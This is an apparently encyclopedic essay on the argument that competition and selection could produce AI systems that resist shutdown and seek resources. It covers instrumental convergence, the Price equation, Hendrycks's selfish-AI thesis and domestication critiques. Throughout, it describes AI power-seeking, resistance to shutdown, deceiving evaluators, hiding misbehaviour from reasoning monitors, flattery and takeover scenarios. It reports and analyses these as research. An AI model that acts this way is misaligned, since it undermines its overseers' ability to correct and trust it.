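# Competition as a source of persistent, resource-seeking AI: the selection argument and the cases that test it

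## Two routes to AI systems that seek survival and resources

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to resist shutdown and to gather money, energy and computing power, even if nobody designs them to. The worry mostly concerns artificial agents, which are systems that have goals, form beliefs about the world and act in ways they expect to serve those goals. An agent that kept itself running and held on to resources against its operators' wishes would be much harder to correct than an ordinary faulty machine.

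There are two arguments for expecting AI systems to seek survival and resources. The better-known one is that an agent with almost any goal would work out that survival and resources help it achieve that goal. The other is based on competition. Where many systems differ from one another, and some last longer or leave more copies than others, those systems come to make up most of the population, whether or not any of them has reasoned about survival or resources. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both lead to systems that look alike from outside, but they rest on different assumptions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

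### The argument from reasoning

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", his word for tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example, which he also used in the lecture transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More hardware would improve its chess, so it has a reason to get more. If someone changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. Omohundro later reduced each drive to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which makes it plain that the same inference would work for any other goal.

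In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be superb at these without being wise, so the thesis can hold even if a truly wise being would see that, say, counting grains of sand for ever is pointless. Bostrom allowed small exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely any given goal is. If it is true, we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine would also be kind.

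Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. A program that can duplicate itself need not preserve any particular copy, so Bostrom thought that for such agents, keeping their goals intact matters more than the survival of any one copy.

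Together, the theses lead to the familiar warning that a powerful system might have any goal, and that almost any goal will give it reason to keep itself running and to take resources that people also need.

The conclusion holds only for an agent that has a final goal reaching some way into the future, makes plans, and understands its surroundings well enough to see how staying on and gaining power would help those plans. Bostrom derived the reason for self-preservation from the future-reaching goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the last two requirements "agentic planning" and "strategic awareness". He contrasted such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the clean-up.

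A modest goal keeps an agent from seeking ever more resources only when something else, such as a deadline or a drawback to continuing, gives it a reason to stop. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile of computers, since building one would delay the milk. But Bostrom showed that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never stop. After making them, it could keep counting and testing them, becoming slightly more certain with each check. If further checking didn't interfere with anything it cared about, it would keep acquiring the means to check.

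### From "useful" to "likely"

Recent critics mostly challenge the convergence thesis rather than the orthogonality thesis, focusing on the step from "this would be useful for most goals" to "most agents will pursue this". Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the second claim does not follow from the first. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few people set out to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. What an agent will do depends on the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful success would be.

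Gallow then tested the claim using decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigned a random number to how much she desires each way the world might turn out, favouring no outcome in advance. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is because, for any set of desires that makes grabbing resources the better act, flipping every number around the average gives an equally probable set that makes it the worse act.

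Biases do appear when there are three or more options, or when choices unfold over time. A Sia with random desires is then more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many simple cases, and to choose options that leave more choices for later. None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such, and the last can even work against survival. In Gallow's example of repeated Russian roulette, stopping ends the game, while pulling the trigger carries a one-in-six chance of death and gives a survivor the same choice again. Far more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with stopping, so, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires will probably pull it.

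Using similar tools, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more support for the idea that they will. Each position an agent might occupy offers it a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it could bring about. One position gives more power than another if its set contains every lottery in the other set and at least one more. An agent with randomly generated goals will choose the larger set more than half the time, since doing so can never hurt it and helps for some goals. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival fits this scheme fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. All-purpose resources also fit, but with more idealisation.

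Most real choices make some options available and rule out others, so neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Three possible outcomes are enough to show this. Suppose position A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves even odds on the other two. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect (value 1) and one worthless (value 0) expects 1 from A and 4/5 from B. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless expects 1/2 from A and 3/5 from B. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, but the ranking was meant to work without knowing them.

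Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than this suggests, and much of the difference depends on whether an agent may care how an outcome comes about. Gallow lets every act lead to its own distinct worlds. A world in which Sia lives and sits idle then differs from a world in which she is dead, so neither menu can contain the other and Tarsney's theorems do not apply. Tarsney treats the two worlds as the same outcome in his model. Neither proof shows which treatment suits the AI systems people will actually build. Both proofs also assume that nothing is known about the agent's goals, whereas developers train their systems for particular tasks.

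Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, has drawn separate criticism. Southan, Ward and Semler reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to serve a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Sharadin raises a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The instrumental convergence argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the accounts philosophers have offered can support the alarming conclusions.

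The remaining thesis is weaker, but the conditions under which it applies are fairly clear. Tarsney thinks it predicts best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because that position is better than almost any other for achieving almost any goal. He thinks it may predict little in a crowded world, where even the strongest agent cannot hope for such power and pursuing power is risky. Bostrom had already conceded that agents competing with others of similar strength may not gain enough from extra resources to justify acquiring them. The argument from reasoning is therefore weakest where there are many evenly matched rivals, which are the conditions the argument from selection requires.

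### The argument from selection

A data centre might run several versions of a small background program, one of which happens to contain a line of code that restarts it after a crash. After a year, crashes have stopped most of the others, so this version makes up most of the programs still running, even though it has no goal and no concept of a crash.

In his lecture, Omohundro said that economics and evolution both push behaviour towards rationality, because rivals in a market have an incentive to find an agent's mistakes and take its money, and competing species do much the same to one another. But he added that competition acts only on the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, whereas a self-improving AI that examined its own structure would consider every weakness it might have. Bostrom similarly notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses money to a clever bookmaker, but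 loses little by them if it never meets one. Tarsney also doubts that optimisation weeds out every agent except the perfectly consistent ones.

Omohundro's limit suggests a way to tell the two routes apart. A system that has reasoned that staying on is valuable would probably resist even a shutdown method that nobody has tried before. If a system persists only because of selection, it will withstand whatever eliminated its rivals but may have no defense against anything new.

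In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. A population changes through selection when it has

- variation: its members differ in some trait;
- heredity: later members resemble the earlier ones they come from;
- differential fitness: members with different versions of the trait persist, or leave copies, at different rates.

The three conditions do not require genes, living bodies or thought. Fitness is only a rate and does not imply merit or intention, so a program that spreads because of a clerical error counts as fit. Populations of AI systems could satisfy all three conditions, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, builds on that possibility to argue that selection favours selfish AI agents.

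Bostrom thought that people could guess a good deal about an intelligent alien's motives because evolution would have shaped it. It would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring. An artificial mind has no evolutionary past, so it need not care about any of these. Defenders of the selection argument reply, in effect, that AI systems may now be undergoing selection too.

Whether the three conditions hold depends partly on what counts as a member of the population, which biologists and philosophers call the unit of selection. For AI, the unit might be a set of model weights (the numbers that training produces), a prompt, a running agent, a product line or a whole firm. Digital files can be copied exactly, so heredity is close to perfect among copies of a single model. It may be weak between one product and its successor if the company retrains heavily. People can also interfere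 on purpose. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. He leaves open whether that control will be adequate.

### The Price equation and a worked example

The geneticist George Price found a formula, also published in 1970, that splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying:

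**w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ · Δzᵢ)**

- zᵢ is the value of the trait in member i, and z̄ is the average over the population.
- wᵢ is the fitness of member i, the number of copies it leaves in the next round (counting itself if it survives), and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next.
- Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies, and this is the part due to selection.
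- Δzᵢ is the difference between member i's trait and the average trait of its copies. E(wᵢ · Δzᵢ) averages that difference over the population, with more weight for members that leave more copies, and this is the part due to imperfect copying.

In a hypothetical population of 100 agents, 40 are acquisitive, meaning they gather more resources than their tasks need, and 60 are modest. Acquisitive agents leave an average of 1.5 copies each, and modest agents leave an average of 1. Let z be 1 for an acquisitive agent and 0 for a modest one, so that the mean, z̄, is the acquisitive share, 0.4.

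Average fitness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. The covariance is the average of w times z, 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, minus the product of the two averages, 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, which gives 0.12. Copying is perfect, so the copying part is zero and the acquisitive share rises by 0.12 / 1.2 = 0.1, from 40% to 50%. Counting the agents gives the same result, since the population of 120 now has 60 acquisitive and 60 modest agents. If the same rates hold for ten rounds, the acquisitive share passes 97%.

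If the developers reset 20% of the acquisitive agents' copies to modest, selection still contributes 0.12. Each acquisitive agent's copies are then on average 0.2 less acquisitive than their parent, so the copying part is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The two parts cancel, and the acquisitive share stays at 40%. In the head count, 12 of the 60 acquisitive copies become modest, which leaves 48 acquisitive copies out of 120.

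The balance at 40% is also stable. With these fitness values, if developers reset a fraction m of the acquisitive copies, the acquisitive share settles at 1 − 3m from any starting share above zero. A reset rate of 10% would let the share climb to 70%. If developers reset more than a third of the acquisitive copies, an acquisitive agent leaves fewer than one acquisitive copy on average, and the trait dies out. At a reset rate of 40%, for instance, the share falls from 40% to 30% in one round and to about 6% after ten.

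So a correction that misses most of the copies can still outweigh a 50 percent fitness advantage. But developers who correct only one copy in ten every round will end up with a mostly acquisitive population, even if they think they have the problem under control. Price's formula does not determine which case applies to real AI systems, because it is an accounting identity that holds for any population. The predictions come from the rates put into it, which are facts about particular markets and companies.

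### Three conclusions to keep apart

The claim that competition will produce power-seeking AI can mean at least three things, and a case that supports one may not be evidence for or against the others.

The weakest claim is that growth-promoting behaviour becomes common. The worked example shows no more than this, and the claim requires only Lewontin's conditions and a reset rate that is too low.

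A stronger conclusion, that systems' final goals become fewer and more similar, does not follow from the spread of acquisitive behaviour alone. If the 100 agents have ten different final goals, with ten agents to each goal, and four of the ten agents with each goal are acquisitive, then the acquisitive share after one round is 50%, as before. Each goal still has a tenth of the population, now 12 agents out of 120, because no goal goes with higher fitness than another. If instead the 40 acquisitive agents are exactly those that hold four of the ten goals, those four goals account for more than 97% of the population after ten rounds. The acquisitive share is the same in both cases at every round, so observing behaviour alone would not show whether goals had narrowed.

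Instrumental reasoning, which is central to the older argument, therefore complicates the newer one. If agents with every sort of final goal can work out that growth serves them, they will all grow, and their final goals will no longer covary with growth. Selection might then favour none of these goals over the others, which matters most for settlers competing over the very long run. Selection would still act on the goals of systems that reason poorly, because those goals translate directly into behaviour.

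The remaining conclusion, that people lose control, is separate from acquisitive agents becoming common. In the example, the developers still decide how many copies of each agent to run and how many to reset. As long as they can change those numbers, they can reverse the trend, even when 97% of the agents are acquisitive. A single agent with a real chance at near-absolute power could also take control from people without any change in the wider population of agents. Carlsmith, who is concerned with agents that plan, likewise separates the premise that some AI systems seek power in harmful ways from the premise that this grows into the disempowerment of humanity.

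Competition does affect control in another way, though, because resetting agents slows the growth in their number. Suppose one developer resets 20% of the acquisitive copies in every round, a rival resets none, and both begin with the 100 agents described above. After ten rounds the developer that resets has about 620 agents and the rival has nearly 2,400. If customers, revenue or computing power rise with the number of agents in use, then selection also acts on developers, and reluctance to reset spreads among them.

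## Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI agents

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers might build altruistic agents, but others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

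Competition between companies drives Hendrycks's story in two ways. Companies hand over more and more decisions because AI agents cost less than people, and they stop checking the results after months without a mistake. An agent might end up with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies also copy whichever agents perform best, so those agents' traits spread. He presents the story as hypothetical and far from certain, and he gives no mathematical model.

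### What "selfish" means in the argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. An animal's information is mostly its genes, while an AI system's is whatever later systems inherit from it, such as its code or weights. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate with him sooner. Neither the lion nor an AI agent needs to intend to spread its information. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks also defines selfishness by behaviour, not intent.

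Under this definition, an AI system that takes over a task and puts people out of work can count as selfish even if it has no idea what a person is. So can a system that says "ouch" and makes its users reluctant to delete it. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder also counts as selfish, despite looking altruistic, because it protects relatives that carry much of the same information. For the same reason, Hendrycks counts AI agents as selfish if they help one another and neglect humans.

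Such a broad definition makes part of the argument true almost automatically. If "selfish" only meant "good at spreading", selection would obviously favour selfish agents. The claim is alarming only if the spreading comes at our expense, which Hendrycks says happens "often". The definition on the website of his later textbook, AI Safety Book, drops the "often". Under that stricter definition, he has to show that agents that spread at our expense will beat agents that spread by serving us. And because ordinary automation can count as selfish, people might still decide which agents to run even if most agents were selfish.

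### Why he expects selection to take hold

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. He expects variation because he expects many systems to spread and slowly get better at particular tasks, which he thinks is more plausible than a single system going from incompetent to all-powerful overnight. Companies, armies and private users will want agents adapted to their own needs. A varied group of AI systems also tends to make better predictions than a single system and is less likely to collapse from one shared weakness, much as a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose everything to one disease.

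These are good reasons to expect different products, but they don't show where the differences will lie. If most products run on a few base models, their prompts and tools may vary widely while their weights vary little. Selection could then change how companies set up their agents much faster than it changes the underlying models.

Hendrycks's condition for heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, so no system has to reproduce. A developer can modify an existing model, or one system can learn by imitating another. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits its architecture, data and training environment from successful predecessors. As an example from outside AI, he cites Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a direct rival's product.

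This is easy to satisfy, since any resemblance is enough. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait itself must help cause some individuals to leave more information behind than others, and the variation must persist without "developmental bias", meaning that the process of making new versions must not keep pushing the trait in one direction, as safety training does. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection could still outweigh safety training, but the result would depend on which force was stronger, as it did for the developers who reset some of their acquisitive agents.

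On differential fitness, Hendrycks lists four traits that might help a system spread: being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining influence. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other closely integrated into a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to deactivate the first, so the second is more likely to persist.

Hendrycks cites the move from rule-based programs to deep learning as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn for themselves, and even their makers struggle to explain what they do. This history supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence that systems have spread by working against their users.

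### Agents that try not to get caught

Hendrycks's most useful example concerns side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. A company might tell its agent to plan a marketing campaign and add "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company might instead add "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects agents with the weaker constraint to generally do better, because they have more options than the law-abiding agents. They may rarely break the law, but they can do so whenever it would help them reach their goal.

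Whether breaking the law is profitable depends on the chance of detection and the size of the fine. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation gains a company 10, the authorities detect one violation in ten, and the company keeps the gain even if it is fined. With a fine of 50, the average cost of a violation is 5, so the violator ends up 5 ahead of a law-abiding rival. With a fine of 150, the average cost is 15, and the violator ends up 5 behind. The break-even fine is the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is 100 here. Institutions therefore determine whether selection favours violators or law-abiding companies, even when the agents and companies stay the same.

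But the fine has to affect which agents get copied. If a company pays it out of profits from elsewhere and keeps using the same agent, selection between agents doesn't change, although the company itself may lose ground to its competitors.

A large fine also may not eliminate agents that are willing to break the law. One of Hendrycks's weaker constraints allows a violation only where the fine doesn't exceed the profit. If the profit is 10 and the fine is 150, an agent that calculates correctly will obey the law and earn as much as an agent that always obeys it, so selection favours neither. If detection later falls to one violation in a hundred, the average fine drops to 1.5 per violation, and the calculating agent gains an average of 8.5 each time it breaks the law.

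Hendrycks makes a similar point about people. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because some people behave well only when they might be caught. The calculating agent would be at a disadvantage only if something penalised its willingness to cheat even while it behaves well. For example, developers might inspect its internal workings, or customers might pay more for an agent that cannot cheat.

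Average gains are also a poor guide when a loss can be ruinous. A company with reserves of 40 cannot pay a fine of 50, so its first detected violation would bankrupt it. If one violation in ten is detected, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten violations. Many copies of one model may also take the same risk together. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that choose between an action that serves their task and one that follows a rule of conduct. If every copy in a lineage always chooses the task, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage can hedge by dividing its copies between the two actions, so selection may favour agents that follow the rules some of the time.

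AI agents sometimes break rules under pressure to perform. *Alignment by Socialization* describes an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform many AI developers use. This is evidence that agents will break rules when they can. Hendrycks's argument also requires that companies then make more copies of the agents that do, and the incident alone provides little evidence of that.

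### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, so selection does not always lead to ruthless agents. Hendrycks considers the main explanations of cooperation and argues that they would mostly encourage AI systems to help one another.

Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry it too. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the recipient is greater than the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks states this rule backwards, writing that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness, when the cost divided by the benefit must be smaller. His conclusion still holds, because the relatedness between a person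 and an AI system is close to zero on any sensible measure, so almost no benefit would be large enough for helping to spread. AI systems would be far more closely related to one another, so kin selection might make them favour their own kind over us.

Reciprocity depends on what each side has to offer. One animal helps another because it expects help in return, or because a good reputation brings help from others. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could lead AI systems to cooperate with humans while humans are still useful to them. Once AI systems are far more capable than we are, he expects them to gain as little from cooperating with humans as we gain from cooperating with ravens.

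Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but it would protect us only if groups that include humans did better than groups made up entirely of AI systems. Hendrycks doubts they would. He adds that competition between groups can make their members more hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack others.

Hendrycks also doubts that highly intelligent agents would reason their way to kindness. Such reasoning would protect us only if moral truths existed, reason could discover them, those truths were good for humans, and the agents acted on them.

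Most of these arguments concern a future in which AI systems no longer need us. Today, people supply their chips and electricity, repair the data centres and decide which models to deploy. The argument against reciprocity is therefore no reason to expect reciprocity to fail now. The important question is how long AI systems will depend on human help.

### Cowen's request for a model

Even if AI systems meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, this shows only that some selection will occur, not how strong it will be or which traits will win. Hendrycks's list of things that evolve in this way includes languages, musical genres and car designs. He explains that these don't threaten us because many are not agents, cannot exist without people or do not compete strongly with us. By that reasoning, the danger from AI systems comes from their being agents that can exist without people and compete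 strongly with us, and meeting the three conditions does little to establish it.

Hendrycks treats the strength of selection as the open question. He thinks it will be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, differ widely and face intense economic or international competition. He suggests that millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Fast generations would speed up selection but wouldn't determine its direction. In his browser example, selection favoured what users preferred, since Chrome replaced Internet Explorer because people found it better.

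In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and questioned drawing such extreme conclusions without one. He wanted the model to assume, among other things, that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, any more than they want ruthless employees.

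He also assumed that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results when nobody can observe all of its work. If the agent doesn't mind risk, such a contract can in theory produce the best possible outcome. If the agent dislikes risk, it will work less than it should but may still do a fair amount. People would stop investing in AI systems that did no useful work, so those systems would spread less.

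Cowen is right that Hendrycks doesn't model human choices, although he does list usefulness as a trait that helps AI systems spread. Pleasing people is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since an AI system can please its user by flattering them or hiding bad news. Contracts have a similar weakness if an agent can make its results look better than they are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Cowen about dominance and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI systems submissive and flattering, with no desire to control us. It warns that such systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects flattery, but he could call it selfish if it helped a system spread at its users' expense.

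He also replies that people's choices are products of competition. If companies must choose the most competitive agent or go out of business, he sees little point in distinguishing human choice from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find this evolutionary argument unconvincing as it stands, and the comparison with domesticated animals is central to the dispute. The critics do accept Hendrycks's conclusion under one condition. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) grants that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

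Hendrycks's later writing mostly restates the argument in words. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a shorter version, and *Evolutionary Pressures*, AI Safety Book's summary of a section of his textbook, still treats selfish AI systems as the default outcome.

### What formal models have added

Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains the model closest to Cowen's request. In it, AI systems belong to lineages that share weights and infrastructure. Each system either spends all its resources on making more copies or gives up a fraction, *c*, to do something useful for people, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned" behaviour. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits a whole lineage at once, and human help can restore the affected systems. People can also reward systems in normal times, and the reward, *B*, is measured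 as a fraction of a system's ordinary growth.

Whether people support the right systems matters most. In the model, people support an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Their targeting, *r* = 2*s* − 1, is 0 if they cannot tell the two apart and 1 if they never make a mistake.

If *r* is 0, selection favours zero alignment, however much AI systems depend on people. A richer and healthier humanity would support every lineage, including those that had done nothing to help, but only the helpful lineages would have given anything up. If *r* × *B* is at least as large as *c*, selection favours lineages whose systems always help. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. Humans can therefore benefit from selection without being related to AI systems, provided they are good at recognising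 which systems help them.

Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 10% and that people direct their support correctly 90% of the time. Then *r* is 0.8, and a reward equal to 12.5% of ordinary growth is enough for selection to favour full alignment.

Human rescue after a shock is a much weaker incentive without rewards. If shocks occur in 2% of rounds and helping still carries a 10% penalty, perfect targeting produces helpful behaviour only 20% of the time. That share falls to about 8% at 90% accuracy and to zero below roughly 86%. Even with perfect targeting, the incentive disappears once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can restore them. These results support Hendrycks's prediction that reciprocity will fail as AI systems become more independent, but also Cowen's view that human choices can favour helpful systems in the meantime.

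Lo and Zhao find other ways the incentive could fade. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people may leave the work to others. When checks are unreliable, severe penalties can favour systems that look compliant or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which penalising models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning led them to hide it and continue misbehaving. Lo and Zhao's results apply to how often systems act helpfully. Their model doesn't assume that AI systems reason about human welfare, and it leaves open what the systems ultimately want.

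Some other models make assumptions closer to Hendrycks's. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), an AI system's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving evaluators. The two are independent, so selection pushes both to their maximum. This result follows directly from the assumption that deception raises fitness without reducing capability, which Hendrycks's critics would dispute.

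*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that better detection reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered fitness, which a competitive developer would not want. Only a combined scenario reduced deception and improved the models' true value without a significant loss of fitness. The paper recommends review by outsiders with no stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards body.

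### Where the argument relies on reasoning

Hendrycks presents his argument as an alternative to instrumental convergence, but he sometimes uses the older argument to explain why AI agents would seek survival or power. He writes that many agents will preserve themselves because they cannot achieve their goals unless they keep functioning, which is Omohundro's point about the chess-playing robot. Hendrycks also expects successful agents to deceive people and gain power because this helps them achieve their goals. An agent could reason this way without competitors, and a population of such agents could show the behaviour even if every agent left the same number of copies.

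Elsewhere the explanation is selection alone, as when a company keeps an AI system because it would be inconvenient to remove. In his slides, Hendrycks combines selection with instrumental reasoning by calling self-preservation, deception and power-seeking "instrumentally useful for information propagation". These behaviours may help an agent propagate without propagation being its goal, as camouflage does for a moth. But if the phrase means that agents choose these behaviours in order to propagate, Hendrycks needs to explain why they would have that goal.

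Hendrycks offers an explanation he calls "fitness convergence". If AI systems could edit their own values, some might begin to value their own fitness directly. Systems that valued anything else would then lose to them, until fitness was the only value left. This would narrow final goals as well as behaviour, but only if other values reduce fitness. A system that wanted to create art would compete just as well if it realised that it should grow before making any.

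In the appendix, Hendrycks also distinguishes selfishness from the drives on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent can sometimes spread more of its information by sacrificing itself for similar agents or by giving up resources to create them. He concludes that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve self-preservation or power-seeking. Selection for selfish behaviour, in his sense, could therefore produce agents that are willing to be shut down, provided enough copies or relatives survive.

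### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks recommends using several imperfect safeguards together. Developers could train agents on goals that balance different moral views, perhaps through a simulated parliament where each view has delegates. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use automated tools to look for deception inside a model. These safeguards would act on the agents themselves, and inspection might detect an agent's willingness to cheat, which fines alone don't remove. But if the safeguards make an agent less competitive, a developer who adopts them could lose business to one who doesn't.

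For that reason, he also wants measures that change the competition. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as they regulate aviation, and countries could agree to limit the pressure to race. He advises against giving AI systems rights over the next several decades, because rights would restrict people's ability to decide which systems spread.

His most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that would stop any selfish system from taking control. He admits that it would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if its members worked together against humans.

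## AI models kept and withdrawn by companies: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are friendly and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce, and a dog that attacks a person is usually killed or never breeds. Boudry and Friederich, philosophers at Ghent and Groningen, base their objection to Hendrycks on this example. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, but argue that this doesn't tell us whether the systems will become selfish, because that depends on who or what selects them.

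Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. In his premises, the phrase means only that the three conditions hold, which is true of dogs, wolves and car designs. His conclusion, however, draws on what selection has done in the wild, where nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks mentions the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, but sets it aside because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs either way, but they think which traits spread depends crucially on whether the selection is natural or artificial.

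### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich judge how Darwinian a process is using the framework of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", with one axis for each way a population can differ from the textbook case. In the textbook case, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes in a trait make small differences to success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Empires are some distance from this case because they grow at one another's expense but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are too, because they spread at different rates but don't mutate.

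Animal and plant cells make at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, which still gives a large population a steady supply of new variants. Computers copy model weights even more accurately, with practically no errors, so copying produces almost no variation. New variants come from developers who retrain a model or change its instructions. Kruijssen (2026) goes further in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writing that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems" because training pulls models towards the same optimum.

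Inheritance also works differently in AI. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, so their family tree branches cleanly. AI developers borrow methods from rivals and build on openly published models, so their lineages mix, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection. They are right about competition between lineages, but a trait can spread faster by borrowing than by descent. If one laboratory finds a way to make agents more persistent and every rival copies it within a year, the trait has spread to every lineage without any lineage growing at another's expense. Which traits spread this way depends on what the borrowers are looking for.

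Natural evolution mostly moves in small steps, whereas engineers can replace a whole design at once. This makes it harder for a trait to build up slowly over many generations, which is how Boudry and Friederich think selfishness would have to arise if natural selection were the cause.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to directed design. Developers choose which changes to try and which results to keep, and the second choice matters more. A breeder whose litters vary at random will still end up with docile dogs if only the docile ones breed. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve us even slightly better to multiply for the same reason.

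Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats count as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and when to release it, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Systems that copied themselves without supervision would be feral, and this is the one case in which the critics share Hendrycks's fear.

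### Domesticated does not mean safe

Domestication means that humans control selection, but they can still select for dangerous traits. An army could select AI systems for lethality, and those systems would be fully domesticated in this sense. Boudry and Friederich point to the American Bully XL, a dog that people bred for aggression and that sometimes endangers its own owner. Breeding can also leave old traits in place. In a blog post about the paper, Boudry notes that cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years under human control. He thinks AI systems shouldn't have even a hint of such an instinct and should never resist being switched off.

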